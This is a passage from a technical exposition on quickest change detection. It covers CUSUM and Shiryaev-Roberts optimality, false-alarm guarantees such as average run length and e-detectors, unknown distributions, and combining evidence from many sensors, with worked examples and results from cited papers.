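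With the example's 0.311 units of information per report, an ARL of 10,000 gives a delay of 9.2/0.311, or about 30 reports. An ARL of a million gives a delay of about 44. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer therefore adds only about 15 reports, or 45 seconds at twenty reports a minute. Doubling the information per report halves the delay.

### Why no rule can do much better

Lorden's *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) showed that CUSUM's worst-case delay is asymptotically the smallest possible. As the required ARL grows, the ratio of this delay to ln(ARL)/information approaches 1, and no stopping rule can achieve a lower limit. Tze Leung Lai later extended the bound to Pollak's less pessimistic measure of delay and to many kinds of dependent data.

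Lai showed where the logarithm comes from, in an argument that Veeravalli and Banerjee sketch. For any rule with an ARL of γ, there must be some moment at which the chance of a false alarm in the next m quiet reports is at most m/γ, since otherwise false alarms would come more often than the ARL allows. A sequence of reports that carries V units of evidence is eᵛ times as probable in an event as in quiet. So if an event begins at that moment, the chance that the rule raises the alarm within m reports is at most eᵛ × m/γ, plus the chance that the reports have gathered more than V units by then. If m is a little below ln(γ)/information, V can be chosen so that both terms shrink towards zero as γ grows, which makes an alarm that early very unlikely under any rule.

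Fifteen years later, Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed the condition that the ARL be large. He proved that CUSUM has exactly the smallest worst-case delay, in Lorden's sense, among all rules with at least a given ARL. The proof requires independent reports and two known distributions, as the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem does. Xie and colleagues add that the exact result applies to a slightly modified version, in which W may fall below zero for one report before it is reset. The two versions differ only if the threshold is zero or less, which no warning system would use.

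### How good the simple formula is

Lorden's bound applies to very large ARLs and is only a rough guide at an ARL of 10,000. A threshold of 9.2 guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000, but with the example's sensors the true ARL is about 90,000. It is higher because a 1 usually carries W well past the threshold, so R exceeds eʰ when the alarm comes, and because R also counts all the starting moments other than the best one. A threshold of 7.0 is enough for an ARL of about 10,000, and it reduces the mean delay from 29 reports to 22. By Moustakides's theorem, 22 is the minimum at that ARL, so the simple formula's 30 is about a third too high. Simulating quiet data is therefore the better way to set the threshold, and ln(ARL) is a safe fallback when simulation isn't possible.

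A continuous version of the problem has exact formulas, and they come closer. Suppose that evidence arrives as a Brownian motion, a path that wanders continuously at random, drifting upwards at rate I during an event and downwards at rate I in quiet. I is then the information per unit of time. Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, give the results for a group of sensors, and for a single one they reduce to

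ARL = (eʰ − h − 1) / I

delay = (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) / I

The proof uses a function of W that grows at a constant average rate. During an event, that function is f(W) = W + e⁻ᵂ − 1. The drift contributes I × f′ and the random wandering contributes I × f″, and f′ + f″ = 1. The reset at zero adds nothing because f′(0) = 0. So f(W) starts at zero and grows at rate I on average, and the mean time for W to first reach h is f(h)/I. In quiet, the drift changes sign and eᵂ − W − 1 replaces f.

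When the threshold is high, the two formulas combine into

delay ≈ (ln(ARL × I) − 1) / I

For the example's sensors and an ARL of 10,000 this gives 23 reports, although yes-or-no reports are nothing like a continuous path.

Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, computed precise delays for normally distributed readings with a standard deviation of 1 whose average shifts upwards. The table compares their figures for an ARL of 10,000 with the two formulas.

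| Shift in the average | ln(ARL)/information | Brownian formula | CUSUM, computed worst-case delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 184,207 | 5,637 | 5,637 |
| 0.1 | 1,842 | 605 | 605 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 49 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 18 | 15 | 15 |

The Brownian formula is almost exact throughout, but the simple one is off by a factor of three at a shift of 0.1 and by a factor of more than thirty at 0.01. The simple formula's accuracy depends on ARL × I, the average information that arrives between two false alarms, and it works when this product is in the thousands. At a shift of 0.01 the product is only 0.5, which is too little for any detector to do well. The mean delay is then 5,637 readings, more than half the average of 10,000 readings between false alarms.

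In the earlier simulation by Xie and colleagues, a detector with a threshold of 2 found a shift of 0.1 after 60 samples. The Brownian formula gives a mean delay of about 240 samples at that threshold when the statistic starts at zero, so the short delay in the simulation was luck.

### Shewhart and Shiryaev-Roberts

The Shewhart chart, the older factory method, compares the likelihood ratio of the latest reading with a limit and ignores earlier readings. For a normal reading and an ARL of 10,000, the limit lies 3.7 standard deviations above the quiet average. After an upward shift of one standard deviation, about one reading in 305 exceeds the limit, so the mean delay is 305 readings, compared with 15 for CUSUM.

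With yes-or-no reports, a chart on single reports can only alarm at the first 1, which comes after ten reports on average when there is no event. The fusion centre can instead apply the chart to batches of reports. If it alarms when a batch of twenty contains seven or more 1s, the ARL is about 8,400 reports, and an event that starts at the beginning of a batch takes 27 reports to detect on average. An event that starts mid-batch generally takes longer. CUSUM has a slightly higher ARL and takes 22 reports on average in its worst case.

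The chart is also optimal in one sense, which Xie and colleagues describe. For a given ARL, no rule is more likely to raise the alarm on the first reading after the change. That chance is tiny for a small shift, whatever the rule, but it is 61% for a shift of four standard deviations, which makes the chart a sensible choice for shifts that large. The chart also needs no estimate of the size of the shift, because its limit on the reading depends only on the quiet distribution and the ARL, while CUSUM needs f₁ to score each reading.

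The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure uses the sum R from the proof above as its detector. R follows the recursion

R = (1 + previous R) × L(x), starting from R = 0

and the centre raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold. CUSUM bets on the single best-supported starting moment, and Shiryaev-Roberts adds up the support for all of them. On the twelve reports in the first table, R ends at 856, of which the start at report 8 contributes 171. The procedure therefore needs a higher threshold for the same ARL. Its origin is in Albert Shiryaev's work on change points with a known prior probability, and it is the limit of his optimal rule as the event becomes ever rarer.

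Shiryaev-Roberts is optimal in a different situation from CUSUM. Pollak and Alexander Tartakovsky proved that it has the smallest average delay when the system runs for a very long time, restarting after every false alarm, before a real event occurs. This seems closer to how an ordinary warning system operates than Lorden's worst case does. How much the choice between the two procedures matters depends on the difference in their delays, which Moustakides and colleagues computed, again for an ARL of 10,000.

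| Shift in the average | CUSUM, worst case | Shiryaev-Roberts, worst case | CUSUM, distant event | Shiryaev-Roberts, distant event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,637 | 7,227 | 4,713 | 3,961 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 684 | 531 | 516 |
| 0.5 | 48.6 | 52.3 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| 1.0 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 14.2 |

For a shift of 0.1, Shiryaev-Roberts has a 3% shorter detection delay than CUSUM when the event starts long after monitoring begins, but a 13% longer delay in the worst case. The gap is large only at a shift of 0.01, where both detectors are close to useless at this ARL. CUSUM is the better choice for someone who expects an opponent to choose when the event starts. Otherwise, the choice of detector matters much less than a good estimate of f₁.

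### Where missed detections went

The first two sections treated missed events as one of the two errors, but neither the ARL nor the delay measures them. If the change lasts, W keeps climbing and is certain to cross the threshold eventually, so the miss rate is zero. Events that would have counted as misses in those sections are instead detected after a long delay.

In practice, this holds only if the event's reports tend to raise W. With the example's scores, that requires more than about 23% of reports to be 1s. If a weak event raises the rate from 0.1 to 0.2, W still tends to fall, and it will reach a threshold of 7.0 only through chance runs of 1s, after roughly 200 reports instead of 22.

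Now suppose the event ends after twenty reports, one minute in the example, and a warning after that is worthless. The evidence from twenty event reports averages 6.2 units with a standard deviation of 3.9, so a detector with a threshold of 7.0 needs somewhat stronger evidence than average to warn in time. In the next table, an event is missed if W, starting from zero, does not reach the threshold within the twenty reports.

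| Threshold | ARL, about | Mean delay for a lasting event | Twenty-report event missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.70 | 900 | 14 | 19% |
| 7.00 | 10,000 | 22 | 44% |
| 9.21 | 90,000 | 29 | 69% |
| 11.63 | 1,000,000 | 37 | 88% |

For a lasting event, going from the second row to the last makes false alarms a hundred times rarer and adds only 15 reports of delay. For the short event, the same step doubles the miss rate to 88%, so the trade-off between false alarms and misses returns. Raising the ARL does little harm to detection only if the event lasts long enough to be found.

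Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, distinguish three cases. Air pollution or contaminated water is worth detecting even after it has passed, and the average delay remains a reasonable measure there. An alarm that comes after a physical attack is no better than none. In the third case the change lasts but the time to respond is short, as when a radar must pick up a target quickly and will then track it for a long time. For the last two cases, they maximise the probability of an alarm within a set window, while limiting the probability of a false alarm in any stretch of m quiet reports, given no earlier alarm.

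CUSUM's waiting time to a false alarm is nearly memoryless, so the two measures of false alarms are easy to convert into each other. At any moment, the chance of a false alarm in the next m reports is about 1 − e^(−m/ARL). With an ARL of 10,000, that is 0.2% for twenty reports and 11% for an hour. The 2025 paper *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* covers a related case, a record of fixed length that may contain a temporary change somewhere. It bounds the probability of any false alarm in the whole record through the average value of eᵂ, and the same threshold works for lasting and temporary changes.

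### Detectors built for short events

CUSUM was designed for changes that persist, but it is also the natural rule for events of unknown duration. Sokolov and colleagues look for the most likely start and end together. The best score over all pairs of start and end is the highest value W has reached so far, so it first crosses a threshold when W does. If the event can last at most M reports, the same reasoning gives a CUSUM that considers only starts within the last M reports. If it lasts exactly M reports, the result is a moving sum of the evidence in the last M reports.

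For yes-or-no reports, a moving sum is a count. Suppose the fusion centre warns whenever the last twenty reports contain eight or more 1s. Unlike the batch rule, this rule checks a new window after every report. Its ARL is about 9,300. It misses at most 42% of twenty-report events, compared with 44% for the CUSUM with an ARL of about 10,000, so knowing the exact duration helps very little here.

*Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues, 2021) assumes that events vary in length and that an event has the same chance ϱ of ending after each report, so its mean length is 1/ϱ. The best rule is then a CUSUM that multiplies every likelihood ratio by 1 − ϱ. For a mean length of twenty reports, the factor is 0.95, and the likelihood ratio of a 1 drops from 4 to 3.8. Evidence from long ago counts for less because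 the event that produced it has probably ended.

They simulated normal readings, allowing a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in any twenty readings. For events with a mean length of twenty and a shift of 2, the discounted CUSUM raised the alarm in time in 78% of cases, and a moving sum over twenty readings did so in 64%. For a shift of 1.2, the rates were 56% and 47%. With a mean length of five, the two rules performed about equally, at 37% and 35% for the shift of 2. When every event had the same length and both detectors were set for it, the moving sum did better.

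They nevertheless recommend the moving sum for practical use, and applied it to finding faint satellite streaks in telescope images. They recommend it because it does not depend on the strength of the signal, which is usually unknown. Counting 1s in the last twenty reports has the same advantage, since the rule and its ARL stay the same whether the event raises the rate to 0.2 or to 0.6. CUSUM requires choosing a rate, such as 0.4, beforehand.

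The optimal rule for detecting a change within a window of fixed length was unknown for a long time. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) notes that the Shewhart chart is best when the alarm must come on the first reading and CUSUM is best when the change lasts forever, so a rule with limited memory should suit the cases in between. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, confirm this for a window of any fixed length, with false alarms limited by the ARL and possibly several separate events. Their criterion averages over an event's possible start times while the detector is still running, instead of taking the worst one. The optimal rule adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible start within the most recent window, much as Shiryaev-Roberts does for the whole past. It compares the sum with a threshold that depends on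 the recent reports, so no fixed threshold is optimal.

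## What the false-alarm guarantee promises when distributions are unknown

The optimality results for CUSUM limit false alarms through the average run length (ARL), the mean time to a false alarm. Two detectors with the same ARL can have very different probabilities of a false alarm in their first week.

*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example of a rule that alarms at the first report with probability 1/2 and otherwise at the seventh, so its ARL is exactly 4. The same construction works at any scale. Suppose an operator tosses a coin and sets the alarm to sound in the first minute if it lands heads and after two years if it lands tails. The ARL is about one year, yet half of all such systems give a false alarm in the first minute.

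Factories use a milder version, in which engineers sometimes make a control chart extra sensitive at the start to catch a machine that is already faulty. Ramdas works out a case with normally distributed readings and an ARL of 100. Raising the chance of a false alarm on the first reading from 1% to 10% raises the chance of catching an immediate shift of one standard deviation on that reading from 9% to 39%. To keep the ARL at 100, the chart must then be stricter, and its worst-case mean delay rises from 10.8 readings to 11.5. This trade-off may be sensible, but an operator who sees only "ARL 100" cannot tell which chart is running.

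Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre (2019) object to the ARL in *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* because it does not limit false alarms at any particular time or keep the variance of the alarm time small. The objection mostly does not apply to CUSUM with a known quiet distribution, because the waiting time is nearly memoryless, but CUSUM's ARL is still easy to misread. An ARL of one year means about an 8% chance of a false alarm in the first thirty days and a 63% chance in the first year.

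### Stronger promises and what they cost

Kuhn and colleagues propose limiting the probability of any false alarm within a chosen period and show that CUSUM remains asymptotically optimal under that limit. Their stricter version limits the probability of a false alarm at each moment, given that none has occurred before. If a 5% limit for a year is spread evenly over minute-by-minute decisions, the limit for each minute is about one in ten million.

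CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts provide a limit of the first kind without any extra work. The Shiryaev-Roberts sum R, as before, grows by 1 per quiet report on average. Stop watching at the alarm or after m reports, whichever comes first. The average of R at that point is at most m. Whenever the alarm has sounded, R is at least the threshold b, so

P₀(alarm within m reports) ≤ m / b

A CUSUM with threshold h satisfies the same bound with b = eʰ. If reports arrive irregularly, m is the number of reports, not minutes.

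Suppose one of the example's 0.1/0.4 sensors reports once a minute. A threshold of b = 525,600 guarantees an ARL of a year. It limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.27% in the first day and 8.2% in the first thirty days, but the bound for the whole year is 100%, which is uninformative. To limit the chance to 5% over the year, the operator must raise b twentyfold, to 10.5 million. An alarm then requires ln 20 = 3.0 more units of evidence, or about ten more reports.

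The limit still grows with time, to 10% after two years. A lifetime bound limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. R cannot provide one because it is like giving a gambler a new coin at every report, and with endless coins one of the bets eventually wins by luck. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, point out that a lifetime bound holds if the stakes for all starting moments total at most one coin. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, suggest a stake for moment s proportional to 1/(s(1 + ln s)²), which shrinks just fast enough for the total to be finite. After a year of minutes, the stake is about one 180-millionth of a coin. For a 5% lifetime bound, an event starting then must turn that stake into 20 coins to raise an alarm.

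| Promise | Likelihood ratio an event must reach after a quiet year | Approximate delay, in reports |
|---|---|---|
| One year to a false alarm on average | 525,600 | 42 |
| At most a 5% chance in the first year | 10.5 million | 52 |
| At most a 5% chance ever | 3.6 billion | 71 |

These delays are calculated by dividing the logarithm of the ratio by the information per report. This overstates them somewhat, but the differences between rows are about right. The lifetime delay also grows with the length of the quiet period before the event, from about 48 reports after one day to 79 after ten years. It grows without limit, so it has no worst-case value. Wald's test with only its upper boundary has the same lifetime guarantee, but after a quiet year it would need about 265 days to recover.

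For a system that restarts after every alarm and runs for decades, a bound on false alarms over its whole lifetime is probably stricter than anyone needs. A bound over a fixed period delays detection less and is likely to be what an operator wants to know.

### A wrong quiet rate

All these bounds assume the right quiet distribution. If the true quiet rate of 1s is p, the example's scores add

1.792p − 0.405

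per report on average. This is negative only while p is below 0.226. The table shows what happens to a CUSUM with a threshold of 7.0, which has an ARL of about 10,000 at the assumed rate.

| True quiet rate of 1s | Average evidence per quiet report | ARL, about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.226 | 10,000 |
| 0.15 | −0.137 | 800 |
| 0.25 | +0.042 | 75 |

An estimate of 0.1 from a hundred quiet reports has a standard error of 0.03, so the true rate could plausibly be 0.15. In that case, raising the threshold to about 11.5 brings the ARL back to 10,000, but the delay for an event at 0.4 rises from 22 reports to about 37. If the true rate is 0.25, the ARL grows only linearly with the threshold instead of exponentially. An ARL of 10,000 would then need a threshold above 400, and the detector would take more than 1,300 reports to find the same event.

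A safer design uses an upper limit on the quiet rate instead of an estimate. Suppose the operator is confident only that the rate is at most 0.15, and scores each report by its likelihood under a rate of 0.4 relative to a rate of 0.15. A 1 then multiplies the evidence by 2.67 and a 0 by 0.71. If the true quiet rate is 0.15, the average factor is exactly 1. If it is 0.1, the average is 0.90, so the guarantee holds with a margin. Detection is slower, however, because each report provides 0.183 units of information instead of 0.311. For an ARL of 10,000, the simple formula gives a delay of 50 reports instead of 30.

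When the ARL is large, no rule can avoid this delay. Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* that, for any set of allowed quiet distributions, the delay is at least about ln(ARL) divided by the smallest divergence of the event distribution from any member of the set. The bound therefore depends on the allowed quiet distribution closest to the event distribution, even if the true quiet distribution is a different one.

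### An event of unknown strength

A wrong event distribution f₁ doesn't weaken the ARL guarantee, because the average factor in quiet times is 1 whatever f₁ is, but it lengthens the detection delay. The CUSUM built for an event rate of 0.4 takes roughly 200 reports to detect a rate of 0.2, whereas one built for 0.2 with the same ARL would take about 115.

One remedy is to scan every possible starting moment, using the likelihood ratio for the event rate that best fits the reports since then. Shin and colleagues point out that the work grows with the length of the record, and that scanning can also invalidate the fair-game argument. With a quiet rate of 0.1 and candidate rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the highest ratio for a single 1 is 6, at rate 0.6, and the highest for a single 0 is 0.89, at rate 0.2. In quiet times the highest ratio therefore averages 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1.4, not the 1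 of a fair game. The operator has to find a threshold by simulation, which requires knowing the quiet distribution.

A detector can avoid this problem by running one Shiryaev-Roberts score for each candidate rate and raising an alarm when their mean crosses the threshold. Before the event, each score is expected to grow by one with each report, whatever came before. The same is true of the mean, so the usual threshold still works. With three candidates, the score for the true rate has only a third of the weight, so detection takes ln 3 ≈ 1.1 more units of evidence. That is three or four more reports for an event with rate 0.4 and about 25 more for one with rate 0.2.

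Shin and colleagues compared these methods on yes-or-no reports whose rate rose from 0.5 to 0.6, with a target ARL of 500. A CUSUM built for the true rate, with an exact threshold, had a worst mean delay of 91 reports. Scanning rates between 0.51 and 0.99, also with an exact threshold, had a worst mean delay of 124. The averaged score used a threshold of 500, without tuning by simulation, and detected late changes faster than the CUSUM built for the true rate.

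### E-detectors

Limits on the quiet distribution and averages over event strengths both fit into the framework that Shin and colleagues introduced. An e-detector is a score M that starts at zero, is never negative, and satisfies

average of M at the moment of stopping ≤ average number of reports by then

for every stopping rule and every quiet distribution in the allowed set. The alarm sounds when M reaches b. The ARL bound takes one line: at the alarm M is at least b, so the average number of reports by then is at least b too. The bound m/b on an alarm within m reports follows as it did for R. Ramdas also proved a converse. Any alarm rule that keeps this promise for every horizon, including horizons that an operator chooses along the way, is equivalent to some e-detector with a threshold.

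The usual construction has three steps:

1. Choose a factor for each report whose average, given all earlier reports, is at most 1 under every allowed quiet distribution.
2. At each report, start a new product of factors from one coin. Each product is an e-process, a running version of an e-value.
3. Add up the products. The sum follows the recursion M = (1 + previous M) × factor.

No step requires a likelihood ratio. Suppose a sensor sends readings between 0 and 1, such as the strength of shaking as a share of its maximum, and the operator is willing to assume only that the quiet mean is at most 0.1. Shin and colleagues use the factor

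1 + λ(x/0.1 − 1)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bet. If x averages at most 0.1, the bracket averages at most 0 and the factor at most 1, whatever the shape of the distribution. With λ = 1/3 a reading of 1 gives a factor of 4 and a reading of 0 gives 2/3, which are exactly the likelihood ratios of the example's yes-or-no sensor. The Shiryaev-Roberts detector for that sensor therefore keeps its ARL for any readings between 0 and 1 whose quiet mean stays within the limit.

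| Reading | Factor | Score M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.00 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 3.5 |
| 0.40 | 2.00 | 9.0 |
| 0.55 | 2.50 | 25 |
| 0.40 | 2.00 | 52 |
| 0.70 | 3.00 | 159 |

With a threshold of 100, the alarm comes at the seventh reading. The average run length (ARL) before a false alarm is at least 100 readings, and the chance of a false alarm within the first ten readings is at most 10%.

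The best λ depends on the unknown event, so Shin and colleagues average over many values of λ. They tested the method on eight seasons of point margins from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed that no margin exceeds 80 points and that the quiet average is at most −1, and they looked for an average above 1 with an ARL of at least 1,000 games. The alarm came in March 2015, during LeBron James's first season back with the team. A CUSUM version with the same threshold took until February 2016, because it uses only the best starting moment instead of summing over all of them.

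Ram and Ramdas show that the loss from assuming so little vanishes as the ARL grows. For bounded readings, they build a detector whose delay matches their lower bound in that limit.

### When neither distribution is known

The bounded-mean detector still needs a limit that separates quiet from event. Saha and Ramdas drop that requirement as well. In their setting, quiet means only that all reports so far come from one distribution, and an event is a switch to any other.

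For yes-or-no reports, a Shiryaev-Roberts-type score accumulates evidence against a candidate constant rate from every starting moment. The detector computes this score for all rates between 0 and 1 and uses the smallest, so an alarm means that no single rate can explain the record. If the rate has risen from 0.1 to 0.4, the recent reports contradict 0.1, the older ones contradict 0.4, and both contradict the rates between. The smallest score is still an e-detector, so the ARL and m/b bounds hold.

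With a threshold of 10,000, the older reports must supply about 9.2 units of evidence against a constant rate of 0.4, and each quiet report supplies 0.226. So an event that begins before roughly the fortieth report is hard to catch, and one that begins with the first report is impossible to catch, because its reports look like those of a sensor whose quiet rate is 0.4. The delay results of Saha and Ramdas therefore assume a long quiet record before the change.

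Under a lifetime bound, the mean delay is infinite in this setting. The event distribution is also an allowed quiet distribution, so the detector must usually stay silent forever on reports from it. After any finite quiet record, there is therefore some chance that it never raises an alarm. For this reason, Saha and Ramdas give a delay bound that holds with high probability.

### Changes that no detector can find

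*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) identifies which changes are detectable at all when reports are independent. A change is detectable in this sense if, under the m/b bound, the worst-case delay for each event distribution becomes negligible relative to the ARL as the ARL grows. The condition is that there must be a countable list of finite tests such that samples from every event distribution pass at least one of them more often than samples from any quiet distribution do.

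The easier cases include readings that lie between 0 and 1 and have a mean of at most 0.1 in quiet periods. If every event raises the mean by at least Δ, one test works for all events and the delay is at most proportional to ln(ARL)/Δ², so halving Δ can quadruple the delay. If the increase can be arbitrarily small, each particular event is still detectable, but no single delay bound covers them all. For example, a sensor might always read 0.1 in quiet periods and, during an event, read 1 once in a million times and 0.1 otherwise, so no test could detect the event before the first 1.

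The ordinary ARL is badly wrong when detection is impossible. Ramdas imagines that each reading is an endless string of coin tosses. In quiet times, one unknown position in the string always shows heads. During an event, every position is fair. No test that uses finitely many readings can separate quiet times from an event, because a mixture of many possible quiet distributions looks just like the event distribution.

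A detector can have an ARL of at least any chosen value and a worst-case mean delay of at most two readings, yet still give early false alarms nearly every time. It picks a position at random and alarms when that position first shows tails, or at a very distant deadline. In quiet times it nearly always picks a wrong position and gives a false alarm within a few readings. On the rare occasions when it picks the right one, it waits so long that the ARL still reaches the chosen value. The m/b bound excludes this rule, which is a good reason to require that bound as well as the ARL.

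### Reports that depend on earlier reports

E-detectors do not need independent reports. The factor's average must be at most 1 *given the past*, so the quiet rate may drift or depend on earlier reports as long as it never exceeds the limit. The basketball example relied on this, because injuries and form affect results for weeks.

This does not cover every kind of dependence. Suppose 10% of a sensor's reports in quiet are 1s, as assumed, but they cluster, so that half the reports that follow a 1 are also 1s. The average evidence per report is still −0.226, but the CUSUM with a threshold of 7.0 raises a false alarm about every 300 reports instead of every 10,000. Six 1s in quick succession are enough to trigger it, and clustering makes such runs more common. The bounded-mean detector with a limit of 0.1 also loses its guarantee, because the rate after a 1 is 0.5, which is above the limit.

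Raising the limit to 0.5 would make the detector useless. It is better to model the clusters and score each report by its probability given the previous one, so that a 1 after a 1 counts for little. Saha and Ramdas construct e-detectors for this situation, a two-state chain whose transition probabilities change, without assuming what those probabilities are before or after the change. For normally distributed data, Kuhn and colleagues mention using a filter to make dependent readings independent before the test. With either method, the ARL guarantee holds only for the form of dependence that the method models.

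### Learned likelihood ratios

When sensors send something more complicated than 0s and 1s, engineers can train a classifier to tell quiet data from event data. If it is trained on equal amounts of both and gives a sample a probability s of coming from an event, then s/(1 − s) estimates the likelihood ratio. *DeepLLR-CUSUM* (2025) uses this idea to monitor computer systems, with a small neural network supplying the log-likelihood ratios for CUSUM. On hourly data from CESNET, the Czech academic network, and on artificial changes, its mean delay was 1.2 to 1.3 samples. A CUSUM that assumed normally distributed data took 1.3 to 1.5 samples, and one based on the errors of a forecasting network took 28 to 55. The gain over the CUSUM that assumed normally distributed data is small, and the paper justifies learning the ratios mainly by the need to detect changes in the shape or dependence of the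 data that don't affect its mean and variance.

The guarantee behind the ln(ARL) threshold does not apply to a learned likelihood ratio, because a learned ratio need not average 1 in quiet times. If it averages 1.05, the product over a hundred independent quiet samples averages about 130. *DeepLLR-CUSUM* therefore sets its threshold by a block bootstrap, which joins random stretches of recorded data, preserving short-range dependence, and measures how long the detector runs before a false alarm. The resulting ARL is reliable only to the extent that the recording represents future data. For example, a year of data resampled from one quiet month would omit the effects of Christmas or a software update outside that month.

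The bounded-mean detector can keep a proper guarantee. The classifier's output s already lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as the reading x, with a limit on its quiet mean. As long as that limit holds, a poor classifier delays detection but causes no extra false alarms. The limit still has to come from quiet data, and it fails if the baseline drifts past it, but it is a single number that an operator can set generously.

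## Combining sensors that are unevenly spread

The delays so far are measured in reports, whichever sensor sends them. People waiting for a warning care about minutes, so the number of sensors that can detect the event matters as much as the choice of detector. From here on, every sensor in the running example sends one report a minute and the ARL is in minutes, so an ARL of 10,000 means about one false alarm a week.

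### Adding evidence across sensors

If sensors are independent, log-likelihood ratios add up across sensors just as they add up over time. Fellouris and Sokolov (2014), in *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection*, state the result for sensors of any kind: the information in a group's reports is the sum of its members' information. If m identical sensors see the event and the fusion centre knows which ones they are, CUSUM on those sensors has

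delay ≈ ln(ARL) / (m × information per report)

With 0.311 units per report and an ARL of 10,000, one phone needs about 30 minutes to raise an alarm, three phones need 10, and ten phones need 3. Beyond about thirty phones the delay stays at one minute, because no alarm can come before the first round of reports.

Sensors far from the event provide less evidence. If an event raises a distant phone's rate of 1s only to 0.2, each of its reports carries 0.044 units, so seven such phones provide as much evidence as one near the centre. This holds only if the scores are built for the weaker signal. With scores built for a rate of 0.4, such a phone lowers the total on average.

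### When nobody knows which sensors will see the event

The fusion centre usually doesn't know beforehand which sensors an event will affect, and pooling all of them is risky. With 100 phones, each affected phone adds 0.311 a minute to the total and each unaffected one subtracts 0.226, so the total rises only if the event affects at least 43 phones. Xie and Siegmund (2013) make the same objection to an earlier rule of this type in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*.

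The simplest alternative is to warn at the first local alarm. Every sensor runs its own CUSUM, and the fusion centre warns as soon as any of them crosses a threshold. A sensor needs to contact the centre only once, which saves battery and bandwidth, but the rule never combines evidence from different sensors.

Yajun Mei proposed in 2010 to add up the local CUSUMs and compare the sum with a threshold, a rule called Sum-CUSUM. A local CUSUM cannot fall below zero, so quiet sensors can no longer cancel the evidence from affected ones, but they still add noise. In the running example, a quiet phone's CUSUM averages about 0.55, so the sum over 100 quiet phones averages about 55, and the threshold has to be well above that. Top-Sum-CUSUM reduces the noise by adding only the L largest local CUSUMs. With L = 1, it stops at the first local alarm, and with L equal to the number of sensors, it is Sum-CUSUM.

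The most thorough rule runs a separate CUSUM for every possible set of affected sensors and warns when one of them crosses its threshold. Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016), in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection*, give the delays of these rules for honest sensors when the ARL is very large. (Their main subject is dishonest sensors, for which they study voting and a sum of the smallest CUSUMs.)

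| Rule | Delay when m sensors see the event |
|---|---|
| First local alarm | ln(ARL) / information |
| Sum-CUSUM | ln(ARL) / (m × information) |
| Top-Sum-CUSUM | ln(ARL) / (m or L, whichever is smaller, × information) |
| Search over all sets | ln(ARL) / (m × information), plus a bounded extra |

For 100 sensors there are about 10³⁰ possible sets, but Fellouris and Sokolov show that there is no need to check them all. For any given starting moment, the best set consists of the sensors whose total evidence since then is positive. The rule therefore adds up those totals for each starting moment and takes the largest sum. Sum-CUSUM does the same, except that it lets each sensor have its own starting moment.

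The "bounded extra" can be large. Fellouris and Sokolov give each candidate set a weight p, with all the weights adding up to 1, and use the threshold

ln(ARL) + ln(1/p)

This keeps the ARL for the same reason that averaging over several event strengths did. If every subset of the 100 phones has the same weight, ln(1/p) is 69, and an event that only one phone sees takes about 250 minutes to detect. If the weight is instead split equally between the hundred possible subset sizes, and then equally between the subsets of each size, ln(1/p) for a single phone is 9.2 and detection takes about an hour. That is still twice as long as if the centre had known where to look. By the theorem, this extra delay stops mattering as the ARL grows, but at one false alarm a week it still matters a great deal.

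### Few sensors or many

Xie and Siegmund simulated 100 sensors with normally distributed readings, an ARL of about 5,000, and an event that raises the mean by one standard deviation at some of the sensors. They also tried a mixture rule, which assumes that each sensor has a 10% chance of being affected and so replaces its likelihood ratio L with 0.9 + 0.1 × L. A sensor with strong evidence of an event then adds about ln L − ln 10 to the total log-likelihood ratio, while a sensor with evidence against an event can subtract at most 0.105.

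| Sensors that see the event | First local alarm | Sum-CUSUM | Search over all sets | Mixture rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 52.3 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The first local alarm is best when a single sensor sees the event and worst when ten or more do. Sum-CUSUM overtakes it when about five sensors in a hundred see the event, or three in ten according to *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021). The search over all sets is at least slightly faster than Sum-CUSUM in every row, even though it had to estimate the event's strength and Sum-CUSUM was given it. Requiring a common start time evidently removes a lot of noise.

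The mixture rule is a sensible default because it is never far from the best. The assumed share of affected sensors, 10%, matters little unless it is badly wrong, and Xie and Siegmund found that guessing too high does less harm than guessing too low. They also ran two mixture rules together on 400 sensors, one assuming 2% and the other 33%, each with half the false-alarm allowance. When the event affected two of the 400 sensors, the pair took 22.9 readings to detect it, while a single rule assuming 10% took 27.1.

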